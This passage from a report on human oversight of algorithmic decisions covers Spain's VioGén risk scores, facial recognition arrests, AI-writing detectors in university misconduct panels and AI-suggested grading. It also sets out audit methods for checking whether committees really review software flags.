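Police also use scores that predict what someone will do. In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form, and a system called VioGén rates the risk of another attack. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a 2022 case from Madrid in which Lobna Hemid told police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and the system returned "low risk". The police accepted that rating, and her husband later killed her.

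Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that VioGén gives each risk factor, such as threats or the use of a weapon, a fixed weight, then adds up the weights of the factors present and compares the total with a set of cut-offs. In an earlier version, totals could run from 0 to about 77, and "medium" began just above 21.9. The designers chose cut-offs that would leave few dangerous cases at the lowest level. They also matched the number of cases at each level to the police resources available, so a "low" rating partly reflects how many women the police can protect.

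The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the security office within Spain's Interior Ministry, set the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The four risk levels are now low, medium, high and extreme. Each level requires protective measures and a reassessment within a set time, from 72 hours at the extreme level to 60 or 90 days at the low one. The system does not use machine learning, and the officer formally makes the decision. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it.

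Officers can override a risk score to raise it, but not to lower it, even when it overstates the danger. They can still fill in the form again before the case goes to court, so an officer could lower the score by changing an answer, without recording an override.

A court case shows why lowering a score can be dangerous. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked for protection. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and officers lowered it to "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without investigating further. In 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection she received.

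### What happened to the women VioGén rated

The case numbers in the table come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). The murder rates come from Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia who studied the earlier version of the system. That version split today's low level in two, so the first row has a range.

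| Risk level | Active cases, October 2025 | Cases ending in murder, 2013–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 (85%) | 0.01–0.02% |
| Medium | 14,753 (14%) | 0.05% |
| High | 988 (0.9%) | 0.32% |
| Extreme | 23 (0.02%) | – |

The murder rate at the high level was about six times the rate at the medium level and at least 16 times the rate at the low level, so the score does help predict murder. Yet Martínez Garay and colleagues list levels for 81 women who had reported violence and were killed between 2007 and 2016, and 64 of them were at the two lowest levels. This is possible because so many cases are rated at those levels. If the earlier murder rates applied to the 2025 caseload, there would be roughly 9 to 18 murders among low-risk cases, seven among medium-risk cases and three among high-risk cases.

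The rates also measure the score's accuracy imperfectly, because police use the score to help decide who gets protection. If protection works, the women with high scores would have been in more danger without it. Martínez Garay and colleagues say the scarce data suggest that VioGén reduces repeat violence.

A flag from VioGén's separate scale for the risk of very serious or lethal violence can justify one decision but not another. The Valencia researchers estimate that about 16 of the roughly 53 women murdered each year had reported violence beforehand. The scale would flag at most about 13 of those 16, along with some 11,000 others. Extra police protection for all of them is reasonable if there are enough officers. Jailing the men before trial would lock up about 846 for every murder it might prevent, which the researchers consider disproportionate.

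They are more worried about foreign-born women, who are overrepresented at the lower risk levels. Officials say this is because these women report fewer new attacks after the first complaint. But they might suffer just as many attacks and report fewer of them, in which case the score would be too low. From 2015 to 2021, about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women, relative to population, were murdered after reporting violence. This does not prove that the score underrates their risk, because foreign-born women also suffer and report more violence in the first place, and the public data are not enough to settle the question.

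### Whether officers accept the score too readily

Officers left VioGén's risk score unchanged in 95% of cases, according to Eticas, which sees this as a sign that they are handing their judgement to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 source, so it predates the current form and rules. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped develop VioGén, defended the high acceptance rate, telling ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the tool and that it reduces the biases in their judgement.

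Officers would probably leave most scores unchanged even if they thought hard about every case. They have just answered the questions that produce the score, so it already reflects much of what they know. The rules let them only raise a score, and only because of something the form leaves out. If officers disagreed with 10% of scores and thought half of those were too high, the records would show changes to only 5% of scores.

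There is some evidence of automation bias. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload does not make the score more accurate, so it is hard to attribute the change to better judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that the system performs reasonably well but that some officers follow it blindly. Raising the risk level also creates work, because the police must then provide more protection and reassess the case sooner. This gives tired officers a reason to accept a "low" rating.

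The system seems reasonably good at ranking danger, and officers probably correct it less often than they could. The child abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could look up records themselves, caught many scores that were too low. Hemid's case does not show which explanation is right, because even a sound tool will give some future victims a low score, and a careful officer might have agreed with that score.

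To find out, the ministry could ask a sample of officers to record their own rating before they see VioGén's. It could also compare cases where officers raised the risk level with similar cases where they didn't, although the extra protection that follows a higher level would complicate the comparison. It has more than seven million assessments since 2007 to draw on. Eticas asked for the original dataset but never got it, so its audit relied on public records and interviews.

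Eticas also recommended that officers justify each score in writing, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. As in the model rule above, this should apply whether or not they change the risk level. The justification would also help the judge and prosecutor who receive VioGén's report, since they may otherwise read an unchanged score as an officer's independent opinion.

### Rules against arresting on a match

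Many American police forces say that a facial recognition match is only a lead. The police in Florence, Kentucky, have such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against a detective. The judge said that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the suit at this stage. The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone.

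A detective can get around a rule against arresting on a facial recognition match alone by adding a photo line-up and calling it a second piece of evidence. Detroit closed this gap in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has a similar law, and that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology.

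Even Detroit's rule needs to be read strictly, because a police force could still treat officers' own comparison of the photographs as separate evidence. The detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case used such a comparison as confirmation. The EU's AI Act will require two people to verify some biometric matches, but the same likeness could mislead them too.

There is little evidence on whether police comply, and most of it is discouraging. Yu and Wessler say that wrongful arrests have continued despite department policies and official disclaimers that a match is not enough for an arrest. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* summarizes reports from January 2025 that officers had bypassed investigative standards and built cases on uncorroborated matches. Detroit's record is more encouraging. Its police arrested three of the 14 people on Yu and Wessler's list, but none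 after the 2024 settlement. That is consistent with the rule working, but three cases are too few to show that it does, and newer ones may not have come to light. To measure compliance, forces would have to publish how many matches led to arrests and what other evidence supported each arrest.

A force could make its rule easier to enforce by requiring staff to state, in every document that passes on a name, who ran the search and what software they used. The warrant application should include these details too, along with any evidence against the match. Before approving it, a supervisor can ask what evidence would remain if the two faces looked nothing alike.

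## Misconduct panels, grading and student support in education

A flag in a university misconduct case usually goes from a lecturer to an integrity officer and then to a panel. The institution has to prove its case, but the burden of proof can move to the student at any stage without anyone deciding that it should.

### From a score to an appeal

The table compares a fair version of each stage with one that shifts the burden. The fair version mostly follows guidance from the OIA, the complaints body for England and Wales. The last column comes from the cases described below.

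| Stage | Fair version | Version that shifts the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The lecturer sets out what in the essay caused suspicion | The referral counts as a finding unless the student objects |
| Response | The student first receives all the evidence, including the detector's report | The student has to respond without seeing the evidence |
| Hearing | The panel asks about the essay and how the student worked on it | The panel asks why the software might have flagged the essay |
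| Decision | The panel asks whether misconduct is more likely than not | The panel asks whether the student has disproved the flag |
| Appeal | Someone new examines the decision | The person who made the decision examines it again |

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, faced this problem at several stages. In November 2024, Newby submitted an essay after working on it with a tutor from the university's support program. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby to the academic integrity officer. Newby denied using AI to write the essay but, according to the professor's report, admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

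Two weeks later, the officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. This surprised the professor, who had expected the officer's team to examine the file and make its own decision. The professor wrote to Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The professor and the officer had each treated the other as the one responsible for the decision. Newby appealed to the same officer, who replied that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough. Newby still had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

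In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial judge annulled the finding and told the university to remove it from Newby's record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also broken its own rules. It had not let Newby bring an adviser, and the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors. The officer also heard the appeal against his own decision, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

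New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, so the ruling does not establish that Newby wrote the essay unaided or that Turnitin's detector is unreliable. A university with the same Turnitin score but a better procedure might have won. Newsday reports that Adelphi defended Turnitin as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", and said the professor had also relied on experience and on the essay's content.

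The panel should have addressed the two clean results, although they would not have outweighed the flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, a flag multiplied the odds of AI writing by up to 80, while a clean result would have divided them by only about five. Students can also submit only the results that favour them. Still, a panel needs a reason to accept one detector's score and dismiss another's, such as better error rates.

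### Asking students to explain the flag

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. Many of the allegations may have been correct. The deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. If the total were right, that would mean about 1,500 dismissed cases.

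The share of dismissed cases does not measure the detector's error rate, because ACU may have cleared some students who used AI and wrongly found others responsible, especially if they had to prove their innocence. NDTV reports that the burden of proof did fall on students, and that the university based its case on a single AI-generated report. Turnitin had warned against using its score as the only basis for action against a student.

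One nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to drop the accusation, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. According to Futurism's *Witch Hunt*, the misconduct board had asked her to explain in writing why she thought this might have happened. RNZ (2025) reports that the university said it regretted the effect of slow investigations on some students.

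UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, reports a similar case. The student's hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was whether the student knew any reason why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. Someone at the hearing then remarked that the student knew as well as they did how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

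A panel can learn nothing by asking a student why the software flagged their work, because an honest student doesn't know and a dishonest one can claim not to know. The question may also do harm, since a student who mentions a grammar checker to be helpful has given the panel something that looks like an admission.

The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* defends keeping the detector, arguing that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools and that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation. That is a reasonable defense of using the score to decide which essays to look at. But the page also says that students can see neither the percentage nor the highlighted text, so they depend on the university to show them the evidence.

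Dropping a case does not undo all the harm to the student. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes the distress that formal investigations cause, whatever their outcome.

### Why findings stood or fell

The OIA published six case summaries with its guidance on July 15, 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). The table covers five of them, including three from the opening section.

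| Student | What the panel mainly relied on | Result at OIA | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Comparison with earlier essays, and the detector's report | Upheld | The panel withheld some evidence and did not properly consider the student's planning |
| International student, coursework | A viva | Upheld | The student saw no evidence beforehand and had no chance to explain how they had worked |
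| International student, module assignment | A viva and its transcript | Partly upheld | The transcript did not contain the admission that the panel relied on |
| Postgraduate | The detector's report and false references | Settled | The institution had not shown how it engaged with the student's drafts |
| Dissertation student | An admission, draft notes, and written and spoken answers | Not upheld | The AI policy was clear and the hearing was fair |

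In the coursework case, Turnitin's flag led to a viva, and the institution then relied on the viva alone. The student said that so much time had passed since the submission that they could not remember the work well. They had used Grammarly and thought this was allowed because English was not their first language. The OIA found that the institution had not considered everything it needed to decide whether misconduct had occurred. A viva held long after the deadline partly tests memory, and honest students also forget their work. A panel could easily overlook this and think it had avoided over-relying on the detector because the viva was separate evidence.

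The finding against the dissertation student did not depend on a detector. Examiners had concerns about the work and held a viva, where the student said that AI had helped to write it. The student had not declared this on the submission form. The OIA noted that the institution's policy explained which uses of AI were acceptable, and that the student knew about the policy from an earlier misconduct case. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA considered the penalty proportionate.

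A flag can also lead to a sound finding about something else. In the module assignment case, the OIA accepted that the student had received more outside help than the proofreading policy allowed. It criticized only the finding about AI, partly because the institution had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language.

These cases show what makes a decision defensible, but not how often panels make the wrong one. The OIA receives few such complaints and thinks students with light penalties may be less likely to complain. Institutions themselves often lack the figures. The University of East Anglia said in a freedom of information response, *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*, that it does not routinely record AI cases separately from other misconduct.

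### What current detectors get wrong

Much of the concern about non-native writers goes back to the 2023 test described earlier, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of English essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged fewer of those essays after the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, so revising with ChatGPT could have protected students from a false accusation of using AI.

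The best commercial detectors now do much better on text that people wrote without AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the detector GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, neither GPTZero nor its competitor Pangram flagged any of 306 abstracts that scholars published between 2013 and 2015. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%, and both studies used fairly polished writing. Detectors do much worse on short answers, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026).

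Other detectors remain useless for this purpose. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 research detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate from 25% to 32% on one detector and lowered it from 17% to 8% on another. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. Bias against non-native writers therefore depends on the detector.

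The evidence on autistic writers is much thinner. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut the posts to 300 words each, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. But OpenAI built the detector in 2019 to recognize a much older model, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic from where people posted. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays, but it doesn't show how those detectors would perform.

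Edited text is now the harder problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also reports tests on published abstracts that were rewritten by an AI model and then run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. The table gives the shares flagged for papers from 2023–25.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own abstract, polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 85% |
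| AI versions after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

The researchers had asked the model to polish the text by improving the prose and making it sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. Some universities would forbid that and others would allow it, and this difference matters more to a panel than the false positive rate.

Suppose that in a class of 100, ten students have AI write their essays, 30 write their own and have AI polish them, and 60 use no AI. At Pangram's rates, the detector flags about ten of the first group, 24 of the second and none of the third. All 34 flagged students used AI, so every flag is correct if the university bans AI entirely. If it allows polishing, only ten of the 34, or 29%, have broken the rules. That share falls to 17% if five of those ten use a humanizer and avoid being flagged.

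These percentages come from abstracts, and student essays may give different ones. But even a perfect detector of AI text would have this problem.

### Recognizing AI writing without a detector

Lecturers often say they can tell when a text is AI-written. In the admissions study, five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, about half of which GPTZero had flagged as AI-written. Given one flagged and one unflagged essay, they would have rated the flagged one as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. GPTZero had flagged 68% of the essays they thought were probably AI-written.

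In that evenly split sample, an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. If only 5% of essays were AI-written, the same suspicion would raise the probability to about 10%. Such a suspicion can justify a closer look but is far too weak to meet the standard of proof.

People's ability to recognize AI-written text varies widely, however. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study by Šindlerová and colleagues in which 60 trainee teachers judged whether student essays were AI-written. Their accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance. In another study in the review, two raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who regularly used AI for writing judged 300 nonfiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong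 about only one.

A panel with readers this good would have strong evidence that did not depend on software. It can't assume that its staff are this good, but it could test them on essays of known origin. The readers, like panel members, should judge a disputed essay before they see the software's score.

Suspicion can also harm a student without any accusation. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for the essays' quality. The program did not use detectors on applications, yet each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. Some unmeasured difference between applicants could explain part of this. If not, applicants were penalized without being told and with no way to appeal, as students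 are when a lecturer marks an essay down on a hunch.

### When an AI gives a harsh mark

Software also affects students by suggesting marks for their work. In a preregistered experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark. Working alone, 1,339 Greek teachers each marked an exercise with five answers, already labeled right or wrong, after seeing a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the suggested mark, and others that an AI had. The suggestion was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the fair mark was 2.

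| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After a harsh mark, the gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as AI-generated. Press accounts conflict on what this means. Parker (2026) wrote in *Humans Monitoring AI* that teachers corrected the AI more than they corrected a colleague. Monash University, which employs one of the researchers, reported in *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that teachers were more likely to accept the unfair mark when it came from AI.

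Monash's account is correct. The suggested mark was three points too low, so larger corrections would have brought teachers' marks closer to 8 and narrowed the gap. A gap could also grow if teachers overshot and gave a 9 or 10, but Goulas and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded marks above 8, so teachers corrected the AI too little.

The figure of 22% depends on statistical adjustment. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Controlling for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics raises the estimate to 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The evidence of an effect is fairly good, but the effect could be anywhere from about 8% to 36%.

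Teachers could find the fair mark by counting the right answers, yet they missed it by 1.38 points on average even when they thought a colleague had set the suggested mark. This gap mattered more than the effect of the label. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own views on grading. According to Silicon Canals, the median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes, so some may not have looked closely.

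For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI seem competent, but their evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. Teachers rated the source only after they had given their own mark. In both versions, they rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to it because of its perceived ability.

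The Dutch and West Point experiments described earlier found no general tendency to follow an AI more than a person, and this experiment found one only when the AI's error hurt the student. A misconduct flag also counts against the student, though the experiment did not test flags or panels. For grading, the simplest precaution is for the teacher to record a mark before seeing the AI's.

### Advisers who know more than the algorithm

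Universities also flag students who may fail or drop out. A wrong flag of this kind usually leads only to an unnecessary meeting, so the person who receives it can reasonably treat it as a reason to start a conversation.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied an advising program at Georgia State University that combined an early-warning system, regular reviews of degree plans and specially trained advisers. In a randomized trial with 1,037 students, those in the program had grade point averages 0.16 points higher after four years than those with ordinary advising, and more of them had graduated after six years. The trial took place at eleven institutions, and only Georgia State had a significant benefit.

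The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers used information that an algorithm would lack. One adviser, for instance, learned that a student could not walk long distances and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. To test for such knowledge, the researchers paired students whose university records were nearly identical when they enrolled, then randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs many times. If the real actions were more closely related to students' later results than the swapped ones were, the advisers must have acted on something missing from those records, or their actions must have affected the results, or both.

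Five of the 20 types of action passed this test, such as developing a degree plan or correcting a schedule. They made up 67% of the advisers' actions, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers "plausibly" used their extra knowledge to target two-thirds of actions.

That is best read as an upper estimate for those five types, because an action can pass the test for other reasons. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule already intend to come back. Three of the five types were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers had spotted hidden trouble, although the numbers alone can't rule out that the advice did harm. The researchers also did not have the warning system's scores and compared students using records from enrollment, so some of the advisers' "extra" knowledge may have been recent grades that the software also had.

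The advisers' notes make the favorable reading more convincing because they mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans. This use of discretion fits the model override rule, since an adviser can name information the algorithm lacked. Misconduct panels can also get such information, but only if they ask how the student worked.

### Whether a warning changed anything

The Georgia State trial tested the warnings and the advising together, so it can't show how much the warnings contributed. Wisconsin's experience suggests that warnings alone may do little. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a dropout-risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about the student. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically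 collect data on how schools responded.

Schechtman and colleagues describe an evaluation by Perdomo and others that used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above a cut-off with those just below it. These students are nearly alike apart from their labels, so any difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the label. The evaluation found only small effects.

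This method provides little evidence about students far above the cut-off, who may have gained more. It also cannot explain the result. Teachers may have ignored the warnings, already known which students were struggling, or offered help that did not work. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the state could not choose between them without a record of what schools had done. A school that uses such a system should record what it does after each flag, even if it does nothing, and compare later results for similar students with and without a flag. Accurate predictions are not evidence that the system helps students, because it could correctly predict every dropout without preventing any.

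### What a fair panel does with a detector score

A university that keeps its detector could use the following procedure:

1. Before any case, the university states which uses of AI it allows. It tests the detector on its own students' essays from before ChatGPT, and on essays that AI has polished in permitted ways.
2. The lecturer who refers an essay describes what seemed wrong with it apart from the score.
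3. The student receives the detector's report, any essays used for comparison and any file data, with enough time to respond and the help of an adviser.
4. The panel asks for notes, drafts and version history. It holds any viva soon after the submission, and covers how the student worked as well as what the essay says.
5. Nobody asks the student to explain the score.
6. The panel decides what the other evidence proves before it considers whether the score adds anything.
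7. Someone who took no part in the decision hears the appeal.

There is a good case for leaving the score out of step 6 altogether, because the student cannot cross-examine it and the panel cannot see what produced it. The score is also often the reason for the hearing, so members who think "most students we see are guilty" have already counted the flag once, and they count it again when they turn to the score.

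The arguments against excluding the score are also serious. The best detectors seem to make far fewer mistakes than lecturers on text that people wrote entirely by themselves. A panel without the score may rely more on a lecturer's hunch, or on drafts that a dishonest student could have generated with a chatbot. Members who guess that software flagged the essay may also imagine a stronger score than the real one.

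The university's rules on AI should decide whether a misconduct panel considers the detector's score. Where students may use AI to polish their writing, the panel should exclude it. Under that rule, a flag in the class of 100 multiplied the odds of a breach by less than four, which is not much better than an admissions officer's guess, and most of the flagged students had done nothing wrong. Where the university bans all AI and has tested its detector on similar writing, the score is relevant evidence, and the panel can consider it along with the detector's error rates. The score alone still should not be enough for a finding, because a student can rebut it only by producing other evidence that the panel should already have requested.

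Excluding the detector's score works only if the referral has other grounds. Lecturers could write down their concerns about an essay before they open the detector's report. If a lecturer had no concerns, and the drafts and viva reveal nothing unusual, the panel has no case to hear.

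## Checking whether the committee is really deciding

A university, employer or police force can adopt all the procedures described so far and still not know whether its committee does more than confirm the software's flags. The override rate is the easiest figure to produce, but it doesn't measure whether the committee's decisions were right.

### What the override rate hides

Suppose software raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and two committees each override 50. Of the flags Committee A overrides, 45 are wrong, compared with 5 for Committee B.

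| | Committee A | Committee B | Upholding every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of right flags rejected | 0.6% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 140 | 100 |

Committee A makes 40 fewer errors than it would by upholding every flag, and Committee B makes 40 more. Committee B rejects 5% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones, so it would do just as well by rejecting 5% of all flags at random. The same was true of most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, who would have done just as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

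An institution needs to know both the share of wrong flags caught and the share of right flags rejected, because a committee that rejected everything would catch every wrong flag. The institution should not set a target for overrides. If Committee B had to double its override rate and chose the extra 50 cases no more accurately than before, its errors would rise from 140 to 180.

Another measure is the share of correct first judgements that members reversed after wrong advice, which shows whether the flag changed their minds for the worse. Like the earlier table of reliance outcomes, it requires a record of those first judgements.

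### Reversals among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's figure on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched sides of the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of 7%.

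That figure is easy to misread because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong, so wrong advice could not have reversed a correct judgement. If only 140 of the estimates had allowed such a reversal, for example, experts would have given way in 27% of them. But some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody repeated the task without it, and an expert whose first estimate was close to the 25% threshold might have crossed it anyway.

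The AI also looks better when measured by the experts' average distance from the true percentage. Without time pressure, that distance fell from 13.6 points to 11.7, even though the experts' switches across the line did slightly more harm than good. An institution should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results, based on the decision it has to make.

The pathology researchers had images with verified answers. But most committees never find out which flags were wrong, so they need an audit to estimate how many were.

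### A blind second review

In the simplest audit, other people decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the flag or the committee's decision. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, explains that people who assess a case in parallel are less likely to bias each other than people who check a decision already made.

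The sample should include both overrides and upheld flags. Reviewing 25 of the 50 overrides would distinguish the two committees in the example, since about 22 would be correct for Committee A and two or three for Committee B. Upheld flags would distinguish them less clearly. A sample of 100 would contain about six wrong flags for Committee A and ten for Committee B, and that gap could easily be chance. The audit still has to cover upheld flags because they include every wrong flag that the committee missed.

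Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 10% of cases, they will disagree with Committee A about roughly 15 of the 100 upheld flags, but the committee will have been wrong in only about five of those 15. Someone therefore has to look into each disagreement, preferably with evidence that neither the committee nor the reviewers had.

The review takes about as much work per case as the original decision. TechDispatch also warns that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their own cases. An institution can prevent some of this harm by reviewing the sample before decisions take effect. It should also commit to reopening any case that the review shows was wrongly decided, and to looking for similar cases outside the sample.

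### Test cases with known wrong flags

Some airports test their security screeners with threat image projection, which adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the threat. A committee needs the reverse test, an innocent case with a convincing flag, to check whether it can dismiss a false alarm.

A university could make test cases by adding invented names, notes and detector reports to essays that students wrote under supervision. Since it would know which flags were wrong, it could directly calculate the share that the committee caught. Twenty wrong flags would usually be enough to tell a committee that catches 45% from one that catches 5%. The estimate would still be imprecise, because a committee that cleared nine of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Some test cases should have correct flags,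 or members could get a perfect score by rejecting every flag.

The results apply only to flags like those in the test. Invented files tend to be tidier than real ones, and a wrong flag designed for the test may be easier to reject than an accidental one.

Members should know that the agenda sometimes includes test cases, though not which ones. The secretary must make sure that no test decision enters anyone's record. A police force should not put a false match into a live system, where an officer might act on it. No institution should alter the flag on a real person's case. After an accidental error, like the faulty scores in Allegheny County, an institution can also check how its committee handled the affected cases before anyone knew about the fault.

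Test cases can also serve as training. TechDispatch cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

### Cases that the software did not flag

Finding omission errors requires sampling unflagged cases, but as the essay and hiring examples showed, a small sample will contain very few errors. Even if a random sample of *n* cases contains none that the software missed, the true share could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. An institution that finds none in 300 unflagged files can therefore rule out only a share above about 1%. If it has 20,000 unflagged files, the software could still have missed about 200.

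The institution can learn more from the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the files where misses are most likely. It might review one in ten files just below the cut-off and one in 200 of the rest, then count each missed case near the cut-off as ten and each of the others as 200. Without this weighting, the estimate of missed cases would be much too high or too low.

As with the extra interviews and anonymous essays suggested earlier, whether a review is ethical depends on whether it can help or harm the person. Carefully reassessing someone whom VioGén rated as low risk can only help them, while reviewing a member of the public whom nobody suspects of a crime risks harming them with no possible benefit.

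### Showing the flag at random

None of these methods shows whether the committee decides better with the flag than without it. To find out, the institution can show the flag in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the others.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge could release them on a signature or require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation for one or the other. The recommendation was based on the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history.

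The trial gives a rare baseline for agreement. According to the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and in 69.9% when the judge could not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. This appears to be the courtroom trial mentioned earlier, in which judges "followed" the recommendations 70% of the time. If so, most of those decisions would have matched the recommendations even if the judges had not seen them. The 95% figure for Spanish police and VioGén has no such baseline.

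Counting errors was harder, because nobody learns how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Random display avoids part of the problem because the two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature. The judge either releases each of these people or gives them unnecessary cash bail, so if one group has 30 more of them among its releases, it must have 30 fewer among its bail decisions. The table uses invented figures.

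| Per 1,000 cases | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 500 | 530 |
| Released, new crime | 200 | 170 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | Unknown | 30 fewer |

In this example, showing the recommendation prevents 60 errors per 1,000 cases: 30 releases that would have led to a crime and 30 unnecessary bail decisions. The total number of errors in each column is unknown. The method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime after release on a signature, whether or not the bail prevented it.

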